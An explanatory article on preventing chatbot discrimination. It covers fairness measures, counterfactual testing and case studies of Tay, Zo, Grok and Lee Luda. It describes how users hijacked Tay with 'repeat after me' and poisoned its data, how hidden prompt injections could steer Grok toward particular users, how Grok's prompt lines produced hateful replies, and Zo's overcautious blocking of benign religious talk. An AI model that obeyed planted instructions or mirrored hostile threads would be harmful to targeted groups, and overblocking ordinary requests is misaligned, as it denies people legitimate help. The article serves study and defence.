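# Keeping AI chatbots from discriminating against their users

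## What discrimination by a chatbot is and where it can be controlled

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Early chatbots, such as the imitation psychotherapist ELIZA (1966), looked for keywords and replied with sentences a programmer had written. ChatGPT and its rivals compose each reply with a large language model (LLM), a statistical model of text, so the reply may be new. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rates the level of bias as low in chatbots with predefined answers, which people can inspect, and as high in chatbots that write their own.

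A chatbot discriminates when it treats some people worse than others because of a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability, or because of something that tends to go with that trait. A control is any measure meant to prevent this. Controls can act on the chatbot's data, training, instructions, inputs or outputs. They can also act on its operator, the business or other body that offers it to users, which may not be the firm that built the model.

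### One request, two users

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a request for five projects for "ECE" from a public collection of chats. The letters can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT sometimes suggested educational projects and sometimes engineering ones. The mix changed when the researchers changed only the user's stored name.

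Either answer is polite and usable, but if women tend to get classroom projects and men circuit-board projects, the chatbot passes on a stereotype, which belongs to the same category of harm as an open insult. Small changes to the story produce other harms. If both users had received engineering projects but the woman's contained more mistakes, she would have had a poorer answer. If the chatbot had declined her request and granted his, the harm would have been a refusal. If it had pointed him to a free course and her to an expensive one, she would have had a worse offer. These harms need separate names because a control that stops one may not stop the others. A moderator can recognise an insult in a single message, but poorer answers, extra refusals and worse offers are usually found only when someone compares what different users received.

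All of this concerns first-person fairness, which is fairness to the person using the chatbot. Third-person fairness is fairness to people the chatbot is asked to judge, such as candidates whose applications an employer feeds into it. Most older research on fair algorithms deals with third-person fairness, but Eloundou and colleagues remark that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Both kinds of fairness can matter in the same conversation. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, a poor letter harms Emily as well as Lakisha.

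### When unequal treatment is discrimination

The law forbids unequal treatment based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. Statutes differ on which traits they protect and in which dealings. Discrimination is direct when someone is treated less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when a letting chatbot stops offering viewings once an applicant mentions her religion. It is indirect when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. For example, a company that takes complaints only through a voice chatbot shuts out many deaf customers, even though it has no rule about disability.

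*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), an opinion that the French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN) wrote at the prime minister's request, discusses both forms. It describes direct discrimination much as above, with jobs and housing as examples. Its less usual example of indirect discrimination is a recruitment chatbot that keeps learning from each interview, which may put early candidates at a disadvantage. Being interviewed early is not a protected characteristic, so a lawyer would want to know whether the early candidates belonged disproportionately to some group. The example is still useful because it describes a chatbot whose standard changes while people are relying on it.

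Deleting the characteristic from the chatbot's information does not rule out either form of discrimination, because a person or program can guess it from proxies, which are other facts such as a name, a dialect or a postcode. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes how married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave each wife a much lower credit limit than her husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Even if that was true, a lending model can produce unequal limits through proxies.

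Some differences in treatment are right. A parent asking about a painkiller for a two-year-old and a seventy-year-old man asking about the same drug for himself need different doses, and a chatbot that gave both the same number would be dangerous. Anthis and colleagues make a similar point about biological sex and pregnancy, which may be essential to a medical decision. A chatbot can soundly base a dose on an age the user has stated, but not on one it has guessed from a first name. Eloundou and colleagues argue that chatbots should avoid differences based on names partly because such guesses are unreliable, though they concede that there is a case for some personalisation where it serves the user.

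The law also makes exceptions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites the American military draft, which applies only to men, and employers' duty to accommodate religious practice, under which a shop that bans headwear may have to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap. The paper reviews 37 fairness benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to score their models, and finds that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences altogether.

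Their own benchmarks pair 1,000 questions for which groups should be treated differently with 1,000 for which they should not. "Difference awareness" is the share of the first thousand in which the model picks the right group. "Contextual awareness" is how often the model is right when it distinguishes between groups. If a model picks the right group 600 times in the first thousand and wrongly singles out a group 200 times in the second, its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. In tests in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure, despite nearly perfect scores on popular older benchmarks. Newer models have replaced both, but the finding is mainly about the older benchmarks, which a model could pass by treating everyone alike, even where it should not.

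### Five ways a chatbot picks up behaviour

Behaviour enters a chatbot at several points, and each offers a place for a control.

**Text prediction.** Developers first train the model on a very large amount of human writing, adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the words people wrote. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, illustrates a limit of this training with three statements that are statistically true in America today: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Reasoning from the first two is acceptable, but a party guest who assumes that the woman in the dress is the nurse, and the man in the suit is not, has done something objectionable. The training objective rewards accurate prediction and does not separate acceptable inferences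 from objectionable ones. Developers can reduce bias at this stage through their choice of training data, by removing hostile text or adding speakers whom the collection lacks. CNPEN gives the example of a system that was built on recordings of adults but must also serve children. The committee also notes that developers must know of a bias before they can correct it this way.

**Post-training.** Developers then train the model on example answers and ratings of its responses. They can reduce discrimination through the examples they choose and the responses that raters reward. OpenAI's researchers found that harmful name-based stereotypes were several times rarer after this stage. Resnik acknowledges progress but doubts that it fixes the underlying problem, since a model can learn to produce favorable statements about a group while retaining the same underlying associations.

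An older attempt to edit such associations directly gives that doubt some support. Many language systems represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. In 2016, researchers found a direction running from "she" to "he" along which "homemaker" and "computer programmer" lay far apart. They subtracted each word's component in that direction. Later work, which Anthis and colleagues cite, found that the words still clustered as before, so the edit was "mostly hiding the bias rather than removing it".

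**Learning from live users.** Some chatbots keep learning while in use. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, which learned from people on the internet in 2016 to make racist remarks. This kind of learning can go wrong even when users aren't malicious. Many systems measure success by engagement, the user's willingness to keep talking, and CNPEN points out that if people tend to respond to insults, a chatbot that maximises engagement could learn to insult them. An operator can switch off such learning, screen the messages that feed it, or change the measure of success.

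The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user speaks. Rewriting it is the easiest control to apply because it requires no training, but it can also make unequal treatment more likely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) prints two sets of sample instructions for an assistant that holds facts about its user. The first tells the model to use a fact where it is clearly relevant and not to force in unrelated ones. The second makes a personalised answer the primary goal and allows the model to omit a fact only if it is completely unrelated and including it would mislead. If one of those facts is the user's religion, the second set gives it far more chances to affect answers on other subjects.

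Instructing a model to be fair can also do harm. Wang and colleagues added four published "be unbiased" prompts to three large models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was once it was prompted to be fair.

**Memory.** Many chatbots store facts about a user and supply them to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT can save a name that the user mentions in passing, and Inflection's chatbot Pi asked every user for a first name. In the sample prompts of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the software selects the twenty stored memories most similar to the new request and gives them to the model. The controls are limits on what the system may store and what it may retrieve for a given task.

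After the model drafts an answer, a safety filter, which is a word list or a classifier, can block or replace text that it flags as harmful. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale and Palomba, 2026) describes a system in which several models evaluate the draft and revise it before the user sees it. In a preliminary trial, the system found violations and produced compliant answers with all eight combinations of models tested. Checking single answers is suited to catching insults and stereotypes, but it cannot reveal that another user received a better answer unless the checker sees that answer too.

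In an opinion from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, CNPEN asked developers to act on the algorithm, the parameters they optimise, and the training and validation data. Whoever builds the system controls all three. The list leaves out the system prompt and the user's stored data, where an operator who never trains a model now has the most influence. Laws add control from outside the system by making someone answerable for the result.

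### The counterfactual test

The committee also insisted that developers measure bias with specific quantitative indicators, and that a claim not to discriminate is worth little by itself. The usual method is the counterfactual test, in which a tester sends the same request twice, changes only the user's apparent identity, and compares the answers. The test descends from field experiments on employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications, some under names such as Emily and Greg and others under names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The applications in the first group received 50 per cent more callbacks.

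One answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence of discrimination than one reply from an employer, because the model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same user differently a minute later. If a chatbot suggests engineering projects half the time and education projects the other half, whatever the user's name, a tester who compares one answer for John with one for Mary will see John get engineering and Mary education in a quarter of trials, with no bias. A single pair can also miss real bias. If the true shares of engineering answers are 60 per cent for John and 50 per cent for Mary, one pair in five will show the reverse pattern. Testers need about 200 answers under each name before a gap of that size is twice its standard error, and many more for rarer harms. Because chance produces pairs in both directions, OpenAI's measure of stereotyping subtracts the reversed pairs from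 the stereotypical ones.

Testers also need to vary the requests. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the ECE request, the answers were the same for both names. They compared only the first reply in each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

People who use the name-swapping test acknowledge its limits. Groups differ in what they ask and how they write, and swapping a name changes neither. A name also signals sex, race, religion and age to varying degrees, so it is seldom clear which of them changed the answer. And the test can detect a difference between answers but can't establish whether that difference is wrong.

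### Why rules for yes-or-no decisions do not fit

Researchers have precise fairness criteria for lending or hiring. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so in lending, groups must have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay and the same approval rate among those who would default. These criteria conflict even in simple cases. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 80 in one group and 50 in the other would repay. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would approve those 80 and 50, which satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to reject some applicants who would repay or approve some who would default.

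An open-ended answer, such as a list of project ideas, doesn't approve or reject anyone, and no later event, such as loan repayment, shows which answer was correct. Testers can create a decision by sorting the answers into categories, such as "engineering" and "other", and then require equal rates across groups of users, but the result depends on the categories they choose. The same answers might be equal in topic but unequal in accuracy, or equal in both but condescending to one group. CNPEN saw a version of this problem in the European Union's 2021 draft AI law, which called for measures against bias without specifying whether to test for equality of opportunity, equality of outcome or something else.

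*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that no single measure can cover all uses. Following earlier work, it recommends that testers first specify the amount, concept, outputs and population they want to measure. In the running example, they might make a modest, checkable claim about how much the percentage of engineering suggestions in first replies to the ECE request differs between users with women's names and users with men's names.

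### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that a general-purpose LLM cannot be fair in the rigorous sense, even on a single nontrivial measure. In their paper, posted in May 2024 and revised in June 2025, they go through the established definitions of fairness and examine what each would require.

One definition of fairness requires that the model be unaware of protected characteristics. A bank can delete the "gender" column from its table, but ordinary prose has no such column to delete. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a woman called Alice found South America easy to travel in because of her Portuguese childhood. Removing her origin would spoil the sentence's grammar or meaning. Models can also infer characteristics they haven't been told. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment in which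 ChatGPT, Claude and others easily guessed personal characteristics from Reddit profiles.

Criteria such as demographic parity need a defined population to compute rates for. A tool that predicts reoffending can be tuned to one court district, but a chatbot serves everyone who opens it, and an earlier mathematical result shows that no nontrivial model can be fair across all populations. Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for similar people, but nobody has a measure of similarity for users who want anything from a poem to a diagnosis. Counterfactual fairness, in its strict form, compares the model's answer with the one it would have given if the same person had belonged to another group. Swapping the user's name only approximates this, because with a different sex or race the person might have had different schooling and work, and asked a different question.

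Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender's model should ignore gender, but a model that helps someone write a delicate email about an incident at work may need to consider it. Removing gender information for the lender makes the model worse at helping with the email, and removing every sensitive attribute would leave it of little use for anything. Combining fair components does not solve the problem, because two components that each pass a fairness test can form a system that fails it.

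The paper's argument is weaker than its title suggests. It contains no theorem of its own, and Anthis and colleagues concede in the limitations section that new definitions might avoid the obstacles and that nobody has yet quantified how far a real system can partly satisfy the existing ones. The argument does show, fairly convincingly, that no developer can certify a general-purpose model as fair once and for all. It is much weaker when applied to a chatbot with one job, such as handling lettings, because the operator knows roughly who the users are and which decisions matter. In an abstract of the preprint, Anthis and colleagues call fairness in particular use cases the "more realistic goal".

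In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 conference paper, Raman, Shen and colleagues accept that fairness depends on context and that the provider of a general model lacks that context. They propose that providers disclose whom they supply their models to, and that deployers, who are closer to the users, do the thorough testing. This division is sensible, but it relies on deployers to look for faults in their own products.

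Another response is to test many uses and weight the results by what is at stake. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) sorts nine fields of application into severe, moderate and mild according to the harm a biased answer could do. The eight models it tested were not consistently fair across fields, and models that reason at length before answering did better in medical decision support and worse in education. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a technical method that adjusts a model's predictions afterwards so that they meet fairness guarantees for many groups at once, though it suits predictions better than open-ended answers.

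Resnik is more pessimistic than Anthis and colleagues. If harmful associations come from text prediction itself, restricting a chatbot to one use will not remove them. But Resnik accepts that a model can be made to give less biased answers, and users see those answers rather than the model's internal representations. A measured improvement in the answers is therefore worth having, provided that testers also check for the same bias in answers to requests that the training did not cover.

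### Judging a control

To evaluate a control, we can ask whether discrimination fell from a comparable earlier measurement and whether the control itself burdened some users more than others. Designers easily miss this burden because it falls on people the control may have been meant to protect. Anthis and colleagues mention "quality" filters on training text that may disproportionately exclude certain voices, and differences between groups in how often models refuse requests. Similarly, a word list that blocks every message naming a disability will stop some abuse, but it will also turn away a wheelchair user who asks which hotel entrance has a ramp. The filter would look successful if designers only counted blocked insults, and they would find the problem only by comparing refusals between disabled users and everyone else.

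## Tay, Zo and Grok: chatbots that took up their users' hostility

Microsoft opened its chatbot Tay to the public on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about sixteen hours later. By then, Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, including racist, sexist and antisemitic ones. Microsoft had given it the persona of a joking 19-year-old American woman and advertised its openness to users. According to Fortune's launch coverage (2016), Tay would get smarter through conversation and would record its chats so that it could tailor its speech to each person.

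### What Tay repeated and what it composed

Much of the abuse required no learning, because a user could type "repeat after me" and a sentence, and Tay would post the sentence under its own name. Other offensive tweets were replies to ordinary questions. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay progressing over a few hours from parroting such material to generating it.

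In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) attribute the change largely to the text Tay learned from. The software continuously added users' conversations to its main database, and users of the message board 4chan, who had found a weakness in the program, filled that database with racist talk.

Users can make a chatbot hostile with little effort, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a chatbot stores what users say about a subject and, when the subject comes up again, replies with one of the stored lines at random. If 10 of 1,000 stored lines are hostile, one reply in a hundred will be hostile. If a hundred people then add ten hostile lines each, 1,010 of the 2,000 lines will be hostile, and anyone who raises the subject will get a hostile reply just over half the time.

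Tay's actual method was presumably more complicated, and outsiders know little about it. They cannot tell whether Microsoft's programmers built in "repeat after me" or Tay picked it up. This matters for control because a programmer can remove a built-in command, but deleting an offensive tweet, as Microsoft began to do that day, does not remove the stored conversations behind it.

On a public platform, a chatbot's answer to one user can be an attack on another, and the hostile replies often harmed people other than the user who prompted them. When a user dictated a slur, anyone who read the tweet saw the insult he had asked for. Schlesinger and colleagues mention slurs against Black people and harassment of prominent women gamers.

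At first, a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and wrote that they did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. He too described a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Staff accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again.

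### Zo and the keyword blocklist

Other developers of Twitter bots were incredulous that Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist, a list of words that a program may not say or respond to. Tay did give safe, canned answers on a few subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. But a list of slurs would not have caught Tay's answer about the Holocaust, "It was made up", because none of those words is offensive. A rule against answering any question containing "Holocaust" would have caught it, but would also have blocked a Jewish user's question about where to find a Holocaust memorial service.

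Microsoft took roughly that course with Tay's successor, Zo, which it released in December 2016 and withdrew in 2019. Zo used keywords to avoid sensitive subjects. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in 2018 that it refused to engage with any mention of the Qur'an, the Torah or the Middle East, even a friendly one, but would discuss Christianity. Some members of the minorities that Tay had insulted therefore could not talk to Zo about their own lives. A counterfactual test that replaced "Bible" with "Qur'an" in "My grandmother reads the Bible every evening" would expose the problem.

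Schlesinger and colleagues explain how such filters work, using a publicly available one called wordfilter. It compares each draft tweet with a list of forbidden strings and discards the draft if it contains any of them, even inside a longer word. Such a list may include the first four letters of "Pakistan", which are a slur in Britain.

Suppose an operator applies the same rule to users' messages. One user writes, "I'm flying to Pakistan for my sister's wedding. What should I pack?" The filter finds a forbidden string in the first four letters of "Pakistan" and blocks the message. Another user writes, "People from that country are all thieves, so how do I avoid renting to them?" This message contains no forbidden string, so the filter allows it. Adding words to the list hardly helps. If the operator forbids "thieves", the filter will also block messages from burglary victims, and "country"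 and "renting" are too common to forbid.

Wordfilter's creator, Kazemi, knew about the side effect and accepted losing a few words, including "Pakistan", to avoid missing slurs. This is defensible for a bot that posts jokes, because it can discard a draft and write another. It is much less defensible for a chatbot that people consult about their own affairs. If 1,000 incoming messages contained the forbidden string, and 980 named the country while 20 used the slur, the filter would stop every slur, but 98% of the messages it stopped would be harmless. Many of those would come from people with family in Pakistan. Some chatbots also answer a match with an automatic warning not to continue, which would reprimand these users for naming a country.

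Schlesinger and colleagues argue that putting "Pakistan" on a blocklist makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible. Their larger objection is that racism is not contained in particular words. They quote the novelist Gloria Naylor, who recalled how people in her grandmother's living room took a slur that white people used against them and gave it their own meanings. A string-matching program cannot distinguish that usage from an attack, and banning the word does not stop prejudice expressed in ordinary vocabulary.

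In their own chat with Zo in September 2017, they said how much they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that combines hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the band up. When they asked what it thought, with a typing error in the question, Zo replied "Choctaw", the name of a people from southeastern North America. They suspect that the program recognised a reference to an indigenous people and produced the first such name it could find. A blocklist would not contain "Choctaw", and adding it would repeat the mistake Zo made with Pakistan. Zo also recognised many electronic bands made up of white men but had trouble with the names of many Black hip-hop artists, which suggests gaps in the text it was built from. In July 2017, in a conversation about healthcare, it had told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent. It is unclear whether Microsoft had already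 made the book a forbidden subject by then.

Schlesinger and colleagues want developers to replace blocklists with collections of conversations in which people talk about race in many ways and in many dialects and languages, and to pay fairly for the work. They also suggest that a chatbot could bring in another with the relevant knowledge when a conversation goes beyond its own. They built neither system, and they argue from examples without measuring how often blocklists turn away the people they should protect. Their main criticism still holds because the failure follows from how string matching works, though how common it is would depend on the list and on the users.

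*How should my chatbot interact?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2020), a review of 56 studies of chatbot design, says that chatbots that try to avoid stereotypes risk alienating users, and it identifies no strategy for preventing this. One tactic it lists for handling abusive users is to ignore the remark and change the subject. Zo did much the same to people who had not been abusive. Later filters use classifiers that score whole sentences, but these also make errors, such as mistaking a dialect for abuse.

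### The instructions that changed Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly on X (formerly Twitter) when a user tags @grok in a post. The model receives its standing instructions together with the posts it has to answer, so hostile text in those posts can influence its reply without the model being trained on it.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in its replies and in some called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused the account's owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

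Suspicion first fell on Grok's system prompt, which anyone could read. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, the company added lines to the prompt over that holiday weekend telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. An earlier version, which Fortune (2025) dates to two months before, had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. On the evening of 8 July xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, and for a time Grok answered only with images.

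A few days later xAI blamed a different set of instructions. A copy of its full statement on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* gives the sequence. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that feeds the bot, and the update added eleven instructions that xAI had already retired. To find the cause, staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. They settled on three of the eleven lines:

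- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply just like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat information that the post already contains.

xAI explained that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech that users had already introduced into a thread. An example helps to show how they could work together. Suppose someone posts a sneer about Jewish surnames and another user tags Grok for its opinion. The instruction about tone makes the sneer a model for the reply. A refusal or a dry correction would be less engaging, and since Grok may not simply repeat the post, it has to contribute something new in the same spirit. The line about causing offence weakens one reason for holding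 back. Once Grok's reply is in the thread, the next request arrives with an even more hostile tone to match.

Matching a user's tone is sensible in most conversations, because it lets a chatbot answer a joke with a joke and a bereaved person gently. But the retired instruction made no exception for abuse, so when a thread attacked a group, Grok could be expected to attack it too. As in indirect discrimination, a rule that applied to everyone put the burden on people who are often targets of hostility. A Jewish user who joined an antisemitic thread to object might get a reply in the same hostile tone.

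xAI switched Grok's replies off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, sixteen hours and thirteen minutes after the update, so Grok's bad spell lasted about as long as Tay's. The company deleted the retired instructions and reorganised the surrounding code. It then tested the repaired system on simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and further checks before release. It also announced that it would block hate speech before Grok could post it, but as The Decoder noted at the time, it did not specify how.

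xAI says it already tested Grok's system prompt against the range of personas found on X before releasing changes. Those tests did not prevent this failure, because the harmful lines reached the model through other code. Reading the published prompt would not have revealed them either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) searched the history of the published prompts and did not find the sentence about offending people. He recommended that xAI publish new prompts automatically when it deploys them, because its manual process had left outsiders with an incomplete record.

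### Could three sentences be enough?

xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, found that hard to believe, because other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small change to their prompts. In Bicking's view, even if the prompt set off the behaviour, the fact that it could do so points to looser safety work on the model itself.

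The ablations can show that this model stopped posting abuse when staff removed certain lines, but not that another model would post abuse if it received them. Testing that would require running the same instructions and threads through several models. xAI's diagnosis and Bicking's criticism are therefore compatible. The instructions could have triggered the abuse, and weak post-training could have made the model susceptible to them. If both are right, deleting the lines stopped the abuse but left the model susceptible.

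xAI's next repairs were also mostly instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes a revised prompt that again encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that they rested on empirical evidence and not on anecdotes. Another addition told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it.

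Within days, xAI found that the old posts could also return through web search. When users asked Grok 4, the company's newest model, for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and sometimes gave that as the answer. Without any retraining on those posts, search had led the model to treat Grok's earlier output as evidence about itself. Willison records that xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity, and later extended the instruction to cases where a user asks for such a search.

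### Further incidents

In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The request came under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). That would fit the earlier pattern of Grok taking a cue from the thread, though nobody has established the cause. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the reply appeared on a Monday and was still visible on Wednesday evening, when it had a million views. Grok's account later called the reply wrong, and when the Associated Press tested the chatbot that Friday, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned employees to appear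 as witnesses that April, according to DW.

Grok failed in a different way in March 2026, when users began asking it for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, reports that Sky News found profane, racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. X deleted posts that Sky News flagged, but announced no change to Grok's protections. Some requests containing the word "vulgar" got no reply, which Harris took as a possible sign that xAI had blocked certain terms. If so, the company had gone back to a keyword list, which users can get around by rewording their requests. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that X was investigating. In August 2026, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users had got Grok to post offensive text by asking it to repeat what they had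 written in their own profiles, a trick similar to one Tay's users had used ten years earlier.

Security researchers had already shown how text planted on X could make Grok treat particular users differently. In December 2024 Johann Rehberger pointed out that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore hide conditional instructions in text the chatbot would read, such as to print a false statement if the user had a certain name, or to replace one city with another if the user was in the United States. Rehberger's demonstrations were harmless, but the same method could aim insults or bad advice at people with Muslim or Jewish names. xAI closed the reports as "informational", a label for findings that a company does not consider faults it must fix. Two months later Fabian Stelzer showed that a post containing a rare keyword and a hidden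 instruction could determine Grok's answer to anyone who used that keyword.

### Hostile users or an inviting design

Tay and Grok took up hostility in different ways. As far as outsiders can tell, Tay's users changed the stored text it drew on for later replies, so abuse from one conversation could reappear in another with someone who had done nothing to provoke it. Grok was responding to users' posts under an instruction from xAI to match them. Deleting instructions was a quick remedy for Grok, but it would not have removed the abuse from Tay's database, and Microsoft never brought Tay back. The difference is smaller for chatbots that search the web, because they can retrieve old posts without having learned them.

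Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and there is good evidence of one. It could also cite XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had launched in China in 2014, which had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* says some coverage called XiaoIce "nicer" or "kinder". If a similar program behaved well with other users, Tay's users must have made a difference.

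But the comparison also counts against Microsoft. XiaoIce operated in another language and country and on other platforms, so its good record was weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare on English-language Twitter. Motherboard criticised the company for seeming to miss how much abuse Twitter contained. Tay's hostile users could do so much damage because Tay would repeat their words and learn from them. Without those two features, they could still have insulted Tay, but getting it to insult anyone else would have been much harder.

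Grok offers better evidence, because its instructions changed overnight while X's users, including those who enjoy provoking chatbots, stayed much the same. The abuse that xAI investigated began after the update of 7 July, and xAI traced it to the design through its own experiments. The company had also changed the public prompt a few days earlier, so the timing doesn't fully isolate the 7 July update. Users also made things worse. xAI said it switched the replies off that afternoon because of increased abusive use, but its staff had been investigating bad replies since the morning.

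Musk said Grok had been manipulated because it was "too compliant to user prompts", but a chatbot's developer decides how far it complies. That holds even for the vulgar posts of March 2026, where users plainly asked for abuse and deserve blame for it. Hindu and Muslim readers who came across those posts had asked for nothing, and only xAI could have made Grok refuse. Developers have since tried to detect hostile users with classifiers and keep their messages out of training, accepting that such users will turn up. Lee had accepted this in 2016, when he said Microsoft would bring Tay back only if it could anticipate them.

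## Lee Luda: control through the training data

On 23 December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, also written Iruda, on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old female university student, and more than 750,000 people talked to it in under three weeks. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reports that the chatbot told one user it "really hates" lesbians, used a Korean slur for Black people, and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them". The South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reports that the chatbot also said it would "rather die" than live as a disabled person. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 or 12 January 2021 (accounts differ).

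Tay had picked up abuse from its users after launch. But Oh points out in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that Luda did not learn from conversations held after its release. Scatter Lab had therefore supplied the material for Luda's hostile remarks before the release.

### A dating app's private messages

Scatter Lab ran two apps that analysed people's chats, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love customers paid about $4.50 to upload a conversation from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app, and get an estimate of whether the other person had romantic feelings. The estimate was based on cues such as how fast that person replied and who texted first.

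South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), later found that the company had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion uploaded messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a response database, from which Luda selected its replies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises these findings.

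Luda's replies were usually messages that real women had typed, often to their boyfriends. People tell a partner things they would not tell a stranger, such as where they live, which account to send money to, and what they think of gay people. A program that sends such messages to strangers is likely to expose both private details and private prejudices. People can't check 100 million answers in advance, as they could a small set of predefined ones.

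Oh reports that Luda disclosed real names, addresses and bank accounts. Kim Jong-youn, Scatter Lab's chief executive, disputed this in the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021). Kim said the company had stripped all letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of about 20 disputed screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". The claim about the database is hard to reconcile with the regulator's finding, unless the company cleaned the replies but not the training messages.

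Luda's persona added to the risk. Scatter Lab wanted Luda to be everyone's first AI friend, and people expect friends to have opinions. A banking chatbot can decline to say what it thinks of lesbians without disappointing anyone, but when a user asked Luda, a message containing a frank opinion was a good match for the question.

Scatter Lab did filter the messages by content. Oh found in the company's guideline that it removed talk that did not suit a female student, such as discussion of military service or professional work. This filter kept the character consistent, but it would not necessarily exclude contempt for lesbians, which a 20-year-old student could express. Oh also argues that the data recorded young women playing a particular role towards men they liked, which may explain why Luda went along with sexual requests. On 30 December a post about sexualising Luda appeared on a male-dominated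 forum, and other users circulated guides to doing it.

Oh doubts that couples' chats contain much hatred of gay people, and since Scatter Lab never published the data, nobody outside the company can check. But a very small share would have been enough to produce hostile answers. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million messages mention lesbians, and 3,000 of those are hostile to them. That is only 0.003% of the database, but if the program picks at random from the messages on the user's subject, three in ten users who ask about lesbians will get a hostile answer.

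### Banned words from 2,000 testers

The company had expected some trouble, so it ran a pilot with some 2,000 people for about six months before the launch. It picked biased and violent keywords out of their conversations and banned Luda from using them. Kim conceded that this was insufficient, because the keywords came from 2,000 people and 820,000 later talked to Luda.

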